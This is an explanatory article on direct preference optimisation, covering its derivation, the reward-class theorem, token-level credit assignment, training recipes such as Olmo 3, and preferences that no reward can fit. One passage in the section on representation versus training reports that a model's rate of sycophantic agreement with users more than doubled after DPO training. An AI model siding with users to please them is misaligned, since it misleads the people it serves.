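# What direct preference optimisation can represent, and how far it extends to sequential tasks

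## What does direct preference optimisation do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a generative model, usually a language model, on comparisons between outputs. Each comparison consists of an input, two outputs, and a judge's verdict on which output is better. Training shifts probability from rejected outputs towards preferred ones, relative to the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that made ChatGPT follow instructions. The paper also proved that the substitute loses no generality under the usual model of preference, and suggested using it on generative models outside language. How far the proof supports such extensions depends on the steps of the derivation.

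### Preference pairs and scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. This distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x). Fine-tuning starts from a fixed model called the reference policy, π_ref. Developers normally obtain it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good sample responses. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt: the chosen response, y_w, which the judge preferred, and the rejected response, y_l.

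Judges disagree with each other, so a model of preference has to give probabilities. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score, here the reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

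The function σ is the logistic function. If the two responses have equal rewards, the judge prefers the first with a probability of 50%. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Equivalently, the difference in reward equals the preference log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the judge prefers the first response and the probability that the judge prefers the second. Each response's single reward must therefore account for every comparison in which that response appears, and real preferences may not fit this constraint.

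### The two-stage method

After the initial SFT, RLHF has two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. If judges preferred response y_w to response y_l for prompt x, the loss for that pair is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). Minimising this loss over all the pairs finds the rewards that make the judges' choices most probable.

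The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. What the algorithm maximises is the KL-regularised objective:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises the difference. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

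All this takes a lot of computation. Text is discrete, so developers cannot simply differentiate the objective through the sampled responses, and they have to generate fresh text throughout training. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also needs a critic, a network that estimates future reward, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Training therefore involves four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

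### From the objective to a loss

DPO rests on a fact that was already familiar in 2023: the best policy under the KL-regularised objective has a formula. To find it, fix a prompt and write the objective as one average over responses from π:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. The task is now to minimise the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into a single logarithm, with π(y|x) on top and π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) underneath. The lower expression is positive for every response that the reference policy can produce, but its values do not in general add up to 1. Their sum is the normalising constant

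Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ),

and division by it gives a proper distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

In these terms, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π_opt is the exact optimum, provided that π can be any distribution. A real network has a limited number of parameters, so it cannot represent every distribution.

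As a recipe the formula is almost useless, because Z(x) runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 responses of exactly 100 tokens. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The sum is still there, but it now sits in a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) appears in both of them, so it cancels:

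P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The right-hand side contains nothing but policies. It remains to put a trainable policy π in place of the unknown π_opt and to fit it by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The DPO loss is the average over preference pairs of

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

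The implicit reward of a response is β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). DPO is thus the first stage of RLHF with a reward model built from the policy itself. The second stage is unnecessary because a policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. According to the theorem of Rafailov and colleagues, restricting rewards to this form loses no generality as long as preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

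### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
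| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.733, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. This policy scores 0.550 on the KL-regularised objective. The reference policy scores 0.3, and putting all probability on A scores 0.307, because the KL penalty of log 2 cancels most of the gain in reward. A larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference. At β = 5 the optimal probabilities move only to 0.568, 0.279 and 0.152, while at β = 0.1 response A gets more than 99.99%.

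We can try to recover the rewards from the two policies by taking the logarithm of the optimal probability divided by the reference probability, shown in the last column. Each entry is lower than the original reward of 1, 0 or −1 by 0.550, which is log Z. Because the shift is the same for all three, A is still ahead of B by exactly 1, and B is ahead of C by exactly 1. The preference probabilities depend only on these differences, so they are also unchanged, at 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 88% for A over C. The shift itself cannot be recovered from the policies or the preferences, since both would have been the same if all three rewards had been higher by 5.

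### What the gradient does

Each gradient descent step on the DPO loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response, y_w, up and that of the rejected response, y_l, down. Both pushes have the same weight, β × σ( implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w ). This weight is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, and it shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward rises further above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

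The weight also keeps the policy from becoming too extreme. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so each comparison in the example has weight 0.5. Once the policy has reached the optimum, the gap between A and C is 2. A pair in which the judge chose A then has weight 0.119, and a pair in which the judge chose C has weight 0.881. Judges choose A in 88.1% of cases and C in 11.9%, so the total push is the same in both directions and the policy stops changing. If the data contained no pairs in which the judge chose C, nothing would oppose the push towards A, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

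Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. When the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, DPO reached higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. When the task was to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summary better than a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Both methods optimise the same objective, so the difference must come from the training procedure.

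### From whole responses to tokens

A language model produces a response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), though the discussion so far has treated the response as a single choice. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Generation is therefore a token-level decision process. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. In ordinary RLHF the reward model scores only the finished response, so the return, leaving aside the KL penalty, is that score. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the implicit reward splits into one term for each token. The same terms apply to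 longer tasks. For example, a trajectory can be an entire conversation, though a person then writes some of the text.

### DPO in current training recipes

Developers who still use DPO tend to place it in the middle of a longer training sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, largely on tasks with checkable answers. No human judged the pairs for the reasoning models. The chosen response came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 from 66.2 to 70.7. Its score on IFBench, a test of following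 precise instructions, fell from 37.0 to 34.4.

The recipe may need changes to work on another model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO run on Ai2's preference pairs that at first left the model less accurate than its SFT version. After the model's developers switched off two mechanisms that balance the load between parts of the network, DPO improved the responses without harming reasoning.

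DPO has become rare among the strongest models, according to two Olmo 3 authors, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, which covers models up to June 2026, Timbers dates the change to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning took over. Several 2026 recipes then merge specialist models by distillation, which trains one model to match the outputs of others. Lambert still expects DPO to help teams that are starting to build a recipe with limited computing power.

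### Representation, optimum and training

A claim about DPO can be about what the objective can represent, which policy is its exact optimum, or what a training run produces. Evidence for one kind of claim often doesn't support the others, as an example with only three responses shows.

A reward function or a pattern of preferences is representable if some policy reproduces it exactly through the formulas above, whether or not training finds that policy. The preferences in the example are representable, since the optimal policy in the table yields them. The exact optimum also depends on which responses the judges compare. If they compare all three, the policy in the table is the only one that minimises the loss. If they compare only A with B, the loss determines only the ratio between those two probabilities. A policy with 0.400 for A, 0.088 for B and 0.512 for C then attains the same minimum,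 although it gives the worst response more than half the time.

A training run uses a finite sample, a network of limited size and an optimiser that stops after a finite number of steps. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the resulting errors in a similar way. Its bounds have one term for approximation (the network cannot express the best scores), one for structural misspecification (no scores fit the preferences) and one for estimation from limited data.

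The form of the DPO loss reveals little about how a trained model will behave, as Olmo 3 shows. For pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, the exact optimum is easy to write down if one ignores the filtering of the data. A text is more likely to be the chosen one the more probable it is under the stronger model relative to the weaker, and the preference log-odds take the Bradley-Terry form, with the logarithm of that ratio as the reward. This formula has no term for sycophancy, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, siding with the user to please them, more than doubled after the DPO stage. The rate was lower when the researchers trained only on pairs judged by a GPT model than when they trained only on the stronger-weaker pairs.

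## Which reward functions can DPO represent?

DPO has no separate reward model, so it can only learn rewards of the form β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where π is a policy. Most reward functions do not have this form, including the one in the three-response example, which gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, solving the expression for π gives 0.5e¹, 0.3e⁰ and 0.2e⁻¹, which add up to 1.733 rather than 1, so they are not probabilities. However, Rafailov and colleagues proved in 2023 that every reward function has a counterpart of the right form that cannot be distinguished from it using any preference data, so the restriction does not limit the preferences DPO can represent.

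### Reward classes

Two reward functions r and r′ belong to the same reward class if

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x),

where f depends on the prompt alone. The proof rests on two lemmas about such pairs.

By Lemma 1, two reward functions in the same class imply the same preferences. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and f(x) cancels from it. Rafailov and colleagues prove the lemma for the more general Plackett-Luce model, in which a judge ranks several responses by repeatedly picking the best of those remaining. The probability of picking a response is its exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over the remaining responses. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(f(x)), so the probabilities don't change.

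Two reward functions in the same class have the same optimal policy (Lemma 2). The optimal policy is π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp( f(x)/β ), so the factor cancels.

The converses are also true. If r and r′ give the same preference probability for every pair of responses, then r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂), so r′ − r has the same value at every response to the prompt. If r and r′ have the same optimal policy, then r′ − r equals the difference between their values of β log Z(x), which again depends only on the prompt. Perfect preference data would therefore identify only the reward class, which is all a developer needs to work out the optimal policy.

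### The theorem and its proof

*Theorem 1. Suppose that π_ref(y|x) > 0 for every prompt and response and that β > 0. Then every reward class contains exactly one reward function of the form β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).*

The 2023 paper splits this into a theorem (at least one such function exists) and a proposition (there is only one).

For existence, take any reward function r in the class and subtract β log Z(x). The result is still in the class, since the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. The formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward, gives

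r(x, y) − β log Z(x) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which has the required form, with π_opt as the policy.

For uniqueness, suppose that two policies π and π′ both give reward functions in the same class. Then β log( π′/π_ref ) = β log( π/π_ref ) + f(x), and therefore

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp( f(x)/β ).

Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp( f(x)/β ), because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. So f(x) = 0, and the two reward functions are the same.

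The result is less surprising once we count the free parameters. A prompt with n possible responses has n rewards, but adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the preferences, so only n − 1 parameters matter. A policy also has n − 1 free parameters, because its n probabilities must sum to 1. Within each class of rewards that differ only by a constant, DPO represents the one for which π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) sums to 1 over the responses. In the three-response example, the class is all triples (1 + c, c, −1 + c), and DPO can represent only the triple with c = −0.550. Some developers of separate reward models remove the same freedom by shifting the rewards to average zero.

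Policies and reward classes correspond one to one, so every policy with positive probabilities is the exact optimum for some reward. For example, a model that insults its users is optimal for a reward that ranks insults highest.

The policy depends on the developer's choice of β as well as on the preferences. In the three-response example, the optimal policies for β = 1 and β = 5 differ, but each reproduces the same preferences when its own β is used in the formula.

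### What the proof assumes

The reference policy has to give every response a positive probability. If π_ref gave response C zero probability, the optimal policy would too, however high C's reward, and the logarithm in the implicit reward would be undefined. A language model meets this condition in principle, because it computes token probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero. But a particular long response may still be so unlikely that training data will never contain it.

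Rewards must be finite, so they cannot represent a judge who prefers A to C every time, because the log-odds of that preference are infinite. Z(x) must also be finite. It always is if responses have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many of them. Without a maximum, a reward that grows quickly enough with length can make Z(x) diverge.

The policy must also be free to take any value, as in the derivation of π_opt, but a real network meets this condition only approximately. All of this assumes that the preferences came from some reward function through the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model.

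### Rewards for single tokens

Theorem 1 treats the choice of a response as a single decision. Reinforcement learning in RLHF works token by token, so it was not obvious that DPO could replace it on tasks with many steps. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO for the token-level decision process. They took this as a sign that DPO could work for multi-turn interaction and multimodal generation.

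In this version, every token has its own reward r(s, a), where s is the text so far and a is the next token. The Bradley-Terry model applies to returns, so the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the first response's return minus the second's.

We find the optimal policy by working backwards from the last token. If any next token would complete a text s, choosing that token is the same problem as choosing among whole responses, so the same formula gives the optimal policy, with a normalising constant Z(s). The best attainable score on the KL-regularised objective is β log Z(s), which is the soft value function, V(s). (In the three-response example, the optimal policy's score and log Z were both 0.550.)

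Now go back one token. Each choice a earns r(s, a) and leads to a longer text s′, from which the best attainable score is V(s′). The formula applies once more, with r(s, a) + V(s′) where the reward used to be:

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( ( r(s, a) + V(s′) ) / β ), with V = 0 for a complete response.

This is the soft Bellman equation. Applying it backwards from the complete responses gives V for every unfinished text, ending with the prompt. The ordinary Bellman equation of reinforcement learning uses the maximum of r(s, a) + V(s′) over all tokens instead of the logarithm and sum, and the soft version approaches it as β shrinks to zero.

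The paper's title refers to another way of writing the equation, in which the Q-function is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′) and the optimal policy chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to exp( Q(s, a)/β ). A language model computes probabilities from its logits (one raw number per token) in the same way, so one can read the logits of any language model as the optimal Q-function for some reward. This Q-function is not unique, because adding 10 to every logit at one point in a text changes Q but not the probabilities.

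In terms of V, the optimal policy is π_ref(a|s) exp( ( r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) ) / β ). Taking logarithms gives the implicit reward of a single token:

β log( π_opt(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The implicit reward of a token is thus its own reward plus the change it makes to the best attainable future score. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a quantity an advantage. When one adds up the implicit rewards along a response, every V in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends remain:

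sum of implicit rewards = return + V(end) − V(prompt).

DPO works only if this sum equals the return, up to an amount that cancels from the comparison. V(prompt), which is the β log Z(x) of the original derivation, cancels if both responses start from the same prompt. V(end) is zero if both responses run to completion. If judges compare unfinished texts instead, V(end) stays in the formula, and a fragment that has received no reward can have a high implicit reward because it could still turn out well. The derivation also assumes that the chosen token alone determines the next state, which is false when a user's unpredictable reply comes in between. An appendix to the paper extends the argument to image generation by step-by-step denoising.

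### When are two token-level rewards equivalent?

The expression r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) is an example of potential-based shaping, which changes a reward function r into

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ is a function of the state. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping does not change which policies are optimal. *From r to Q* defines two token-level rewards as equivalent if shaping turns one into the other. Its main theorem is that every resulting class contains a reward of the form β log π(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s), given that V is zero at the end of every response. The paper concludes that DPO can represent any dense reward, meaning a reward that can differ from zero at every token.

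The definition of equivalence needs a similar condition on Φ. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires Φ = 0 at terminal states. Without this condition, any two token-level rewards for text would be equivalent, even a reward for politeness and a reward for insults. For any two rewards r and r′, we can define Φ(s) as the sum of r′ − r over the tokens that led from the prompt to s. Each text has only one history, so this defines Φ everywhere, and Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals r′(s, a) − r(s, a).

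With Φ = 0 at the end of every complete response, equivalence has a simple meaning. *Two token-level rewards are equivalent exactly when, for each prompt, the returns they give to complete responses differ by a constant.*

For one direction, the shaping terms add up to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt) over a complete response, which changes the return of every response by the same amount, −Φ(prompt). For the other direction, suppose that the return of every complete response is higher by c under r′ than under r. Let Φ(s) be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens that led to s, minus c. Then Φ is zero at the end of every complete response, and Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals r′(s, a) − r(s, a), so r′ is a shaped version of r.

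"Any dense reward" therefore means any return over complete responses, and the set of preferences that DPO can represent is no larger than before. The same result follows from adding up the token rewards of each response, calling the total r(x, y) and applying Theorem 1. The 2024 derivation adds an interpretation of each token's share of the implicit reward. It also clarifies what the extension to longer tasks requires. If a model writes every token of a trajectory, and preferences depend on the returns of complete trajectories from a common start, then some policy reproduces those preferences, however the rewards are distributed along the trajectory.

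Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues define data as sufficient for a purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. Their setting differs slightly from RLHF because later rewards count for less, but the criterion also applies to RLHF. Comparisons between complete responses are sufficient for computing the optimal policy, since equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, but no number of these comparisons is sufficient for finding out which tokens the annotator rewarded.

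### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary consists of A and B and every response has two tokens. The reference policy gives each token a probability of 0.5 at each step, and β = 1. The returns are 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for both BA and BB. At first, the annotator rewards only the finished response, so the first token has no reward of its own.

The soft Bellman equation gives, from the end backwards:

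- after A: V = log( 0.5e² + 0.5e⁰ ) = log 4.195 = 1.434
- after B: V = log( 0.5e¹ + 0.5e¹ ) = 1
- at the start: V = log( 0.5e^1.434 + 0.5e¹ ) = log 3.456 = 1.240

The first token A has an implicit reward of 0 + 1.434 − 1.240 = 0.194. A second A has 2 + 0 − 1.434 = 0.566. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Response | Return | Implicit reward of first token | Implicit reward of second token | Sum | Optimal probability |
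|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 | 0.534 |
| AB | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | 0.072 |
| BA | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 0.197 |
| BB | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 0.197 |

Each sum is the return minus 1.240, which matches the formula. The first A has a positive implicit reward even though, under the reference policy, responses that start with A and responses that start with B both have an average return of 1. The soft value is higher after A because a good policy will usually choose the second A.

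Suppose another annotator gives 2 points for starting with A and 1 point for starting with B, then takes away 2 points if B follows A. The returns are still 2, 0, 1 and 1. The soft values change to −0.566 after A and 0 after B, while V at the start stays at 1.240. The first A now has an implicit reward of 2 − 0.566 − 1.240, which is again 0.194, and every other number in the table is also unchanged. The two annotators reward different tokens, but they would produce identical preference data and identical DPO models.

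We could distinguish the two annotators by asking them to judge unfinished responses. If they compare A with B after one token, the first annotator has no preference, while the second prefers A with probability 73%. Applying the DPO formula to the same fragments gives σ(0.194 + 0.240), or about 61%. This matches neither annotator, because V(end) is not zero for a fragment.

The division between tokens also depends on the reference policy. If it chose A after A with a probability of 0.99 and everything else stayed the same, the first A would have an implicit reward of 0.378 and the second only 0.009. The second A is still just as necessary for the return of 2, but it earns little reward because the reference policy would almost always write it anyway.

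### Early evidence of credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which actions in a trajectory are responsible for its result. To see whether a DPO model does this, Rafailov and colleagues trained the language model Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit TL;DR dataset of forum posts and summaries, then coloured each token of a summary according to its implicit reward. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became 250,000 and the entry-level job a management position. The tokens with the two errors had noticeably low implicit rewards, even though the second error came after the first, while the other tokens kept roughly the values they had in the correct summary. The paper's appendix has two more edited summaries, one with an invented "busted knee" and one with a misplaced iPhone.

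Three hand-made examples cannot establish how often this works, and the researchers describe the result as qualitative. The formula also predicts the same result for an annotator who judges only whole summaries. An error lowers the best score that the rest of the summary can still reach, so V falls at that point, just as B after A has an implicit reward of −1.434 in the two-token example. The colours therefore suggest that the trained model approximates changes in V, but they don't show where the annotator's rewards were.

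The other experiment concerned search. Some systems improve their output by exploring several continuations and using a reward model and a separate value network to choose between them. The token formula implies that an optimal DPO policy makes both unnecessary. Rearranged and added up over the first K tokens, it becomes

sum of β log π_opt(a|s) = sum of ( r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) ) + V(text reached) − V(prompt).

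V(prompt) is the same for all continuations, so searching for the most probable text under the policy is the same as searching for the best combination of reward, probability under the reference policy and future value. Beam search is a simple way to do this. It extends several texts in parallel and keeps only the most probable at each step.

*From r to Q* tests models trained at three values of β, using 256 held-out prompts. GPT-4 compared each generated summary with the one that human judges had preferred in the dataset. The win rate was 10–15% higher with five beams than with one. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward.

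With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But beam search can also help language models that haven't been trained with DPO, so the gain is only weak evidence for the theory. The decline with more beams shows that the trained policy was not an exact optimum for what GPT-4 preferred.

### Later tests of token-level credit

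Another illustration is less favourable to DPO. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO with DPO-BMC, a variant it proposes, on a pair of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. DPO gave nearly uniform implicit rewards to the tokens. It gave lower rewards to some wrong ones, such as an incorrect "13", but missed subtler differences between the two responses. This is a single pair, chosen to illustrate a rival method, so it carries about as much weight as the coloured summaries.

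In a larger test, reported in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with a DPO-style objective on 90% of a dataset of preference pairs and tested them on the rest. For each test pair, he kept only the first half of each response and checked whether the preferred response already had the higher implicit reward. It did in 73.6% to 79.8% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 78.2% to 84.4% for whole responses.

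The formula accounts for this because, if all the reward comes at the end, the implicit reward of half a response is V(half) − V(prompt), so comparing two halves means comparing how well each is likely to turn out. Ordinary reward models, which learn only from their output at the last token, were mostly close to chance on the halves, at 48.0% to 60.1%, though they beat DPO on whole responses. Nikulkov's method trains the output at every token to predict the final score. It did worse than DPO on halves for three of the seven models (Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters) but reached 88.9% with 32 billion parameters, against DPO's 78.3%.

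Predicting the winner from half a response is easier than finding the step that went wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can identify the earliest wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model cannot score well by always giving the same verdict. Nikulkov reports an average F1 of 43.2 for a DPO-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 72.1 on school-level problems and 26.7 on the hardest set. His own method, which like DPO uses no step labels, averaged 44.9, while a model with 72 billion parameters trained on step labels averaged 78.3.

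Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that the training signal is part of the problem. A preference pair constrains only the total credit for each of its two responses, and many ways of dividing credit between tokens give the same totals. They therefore call the token credits "weakly identified".

Suppose the data in the two-token example contained only comparisons of AA with BB. Any policy whose implicit rewards for the two responses differ by 1 would then minimise the loss. One such policy chooses A first with a probability of 0.731 and the second token at random, which puts all the credit on the first token. Another chooses the first token at random and then chooses A with a probability of 0.731 after either start, which puts all the credit on the second token.

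Enough comparisons among all four responses would remove this freedom, because they would determine the policy and therefore every token's implicit reward. But they would not show whether the annotator had rewarded the first token or the second. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so both kinds of ambiguity affect a trained model.

To reduce the first, Gao and colleagues trained a model to predict from every prefix of a solution whether the final answer would be correct. They compared it with a DPO model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. In the table, "selection" is the accuracy from using the model to pick one of up to 64 candidate solutions, and "error location" is the F1 score for finding the earliest wrong step.

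| Base model | Selection, DPO | Selection, prefix training | Error location, DPO | Error location, prefix training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

DPO is only slightly behind at ranking complete solutions but further behind at finding the error. This would be expected if training determines the total rewards better than how they are divided within a solution. Gao and colleagues point out another possible cause, which is that the candidate solutions came from the same model as the training data, while the error-location test used solutions in a different format. A wrong step also doesn't always make a correct answer much less likely, since a model may later correct its mistake. An accurate estimate of V could therefore miss errors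 that the benchmark counts.

Token credits may also shift during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward over a training run. The ranking of tokens gradually approached the final one, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top 20% at the end. The tokens identified as important using a DPO model may therefore depend on the checkpoint.

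Gao and colleagues tested whether token credits help to train another model, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. When they added the DPO model's token rewards to a reward for correct final answers, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 33.5% to 34.3% for Qwen3 8B and from 4.2% to 4.5% for Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy fell from 14.5% to 14.0% for Qwen3 0.6B and from 9.8% to 8.8% for Llama 3.2 3B. Token rewards from the model with prefix training raised accuracy for all four, though for Llama 3.2 3B only from 9.8% to 9.9%.

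## What if no score can reproduce the preferences?

Theorem 1 covers every reward function, but it assumes that some reward function produced the preferences. A judge or a group of judges may have preferences that no scores can reproduce. DPO still returns a policy in that case, but the policy can depend on which pairs the judges compared.

### The triangle condition

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference log-odds of A over B equal r(A) − r(B). Write ℓ(A, B) for these log-odds. Adding them up around three responses to the same prompt gives

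ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) = 0.

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every three responses, the scores r(A) = ℓ(A, Y₀) reproduce every preference, where Y₀ is any response chosen as a baseline. This is because the condition for A, B and Y₀ gives ℓ(A, B) = r(A) − r(B).

Cyclic preferences violate the condition. Suppose the judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the three sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, instead of 0. If the judges compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, so DPO predicts 50% for every pair and leaves the policy the same as the reference policy.

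Scores can also fail to reproduce preferences that have a consistent ordering. Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.9. The first two probabilities each give log-odds of 0.405, so Bradley-Terry requires log-odds of 0.811 for A over C, or a probability of 0.69. A judge who overlooks small differences but notices large ones could easily produce the 0.9. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores preserve the order but predict probabilities of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82, all of which are wrong.

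### Triangle-curl

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* turns the condition into a measure of how badly preferences violate it. This measure, the triangle-curl, is the average of the squared sum of the three log-odds, over a prompt and three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, apart from cases with probability zero.

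The paper relates triangle-curl to excess loss, the amount by which the DPO loss exceeds the lowest value that any predictor could reach, including one that is free to give each pair its own probability. For any family of scores,

lowest excess loss ≤ (1/8) × approximation error + (1/24) × triangle-curl.

The constants come from scoring each response by its average log-odds against a randomly drawn opponent. The differences between these scores are as close to the true log-odds in mean square as any scores' can be, and the mean squared gap that remains is exactly one third of the triangle-curl. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most 1/4, so an error of u in the log-odds adds at most u²/8 to the expected loss. Multiplying 1/8 by 1/3 gives 1/24. The approximation error measures how closely the chosen family can match the ideal scores.

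A lower bound of (δ²/6) × triangle-curl also holds if every preference probability, both the judges' and those of every model in the family, lies between δ and 1 − δ. If some preferences are nearly certain, δ must be tiny and the bound is of little use. Both bounds assume that the log-odds are finite, that swapping the two responses does not change the judges' preference, and that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from one distribution.

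In the examples, let each draw be A, B or C with equal probability, so that a response sometimes meets itself.

| Preferences | Sum around the triangle | Triangle-curl | Upper bound | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 2.08 | 0.961 | 0.0400 | 0.0378 |
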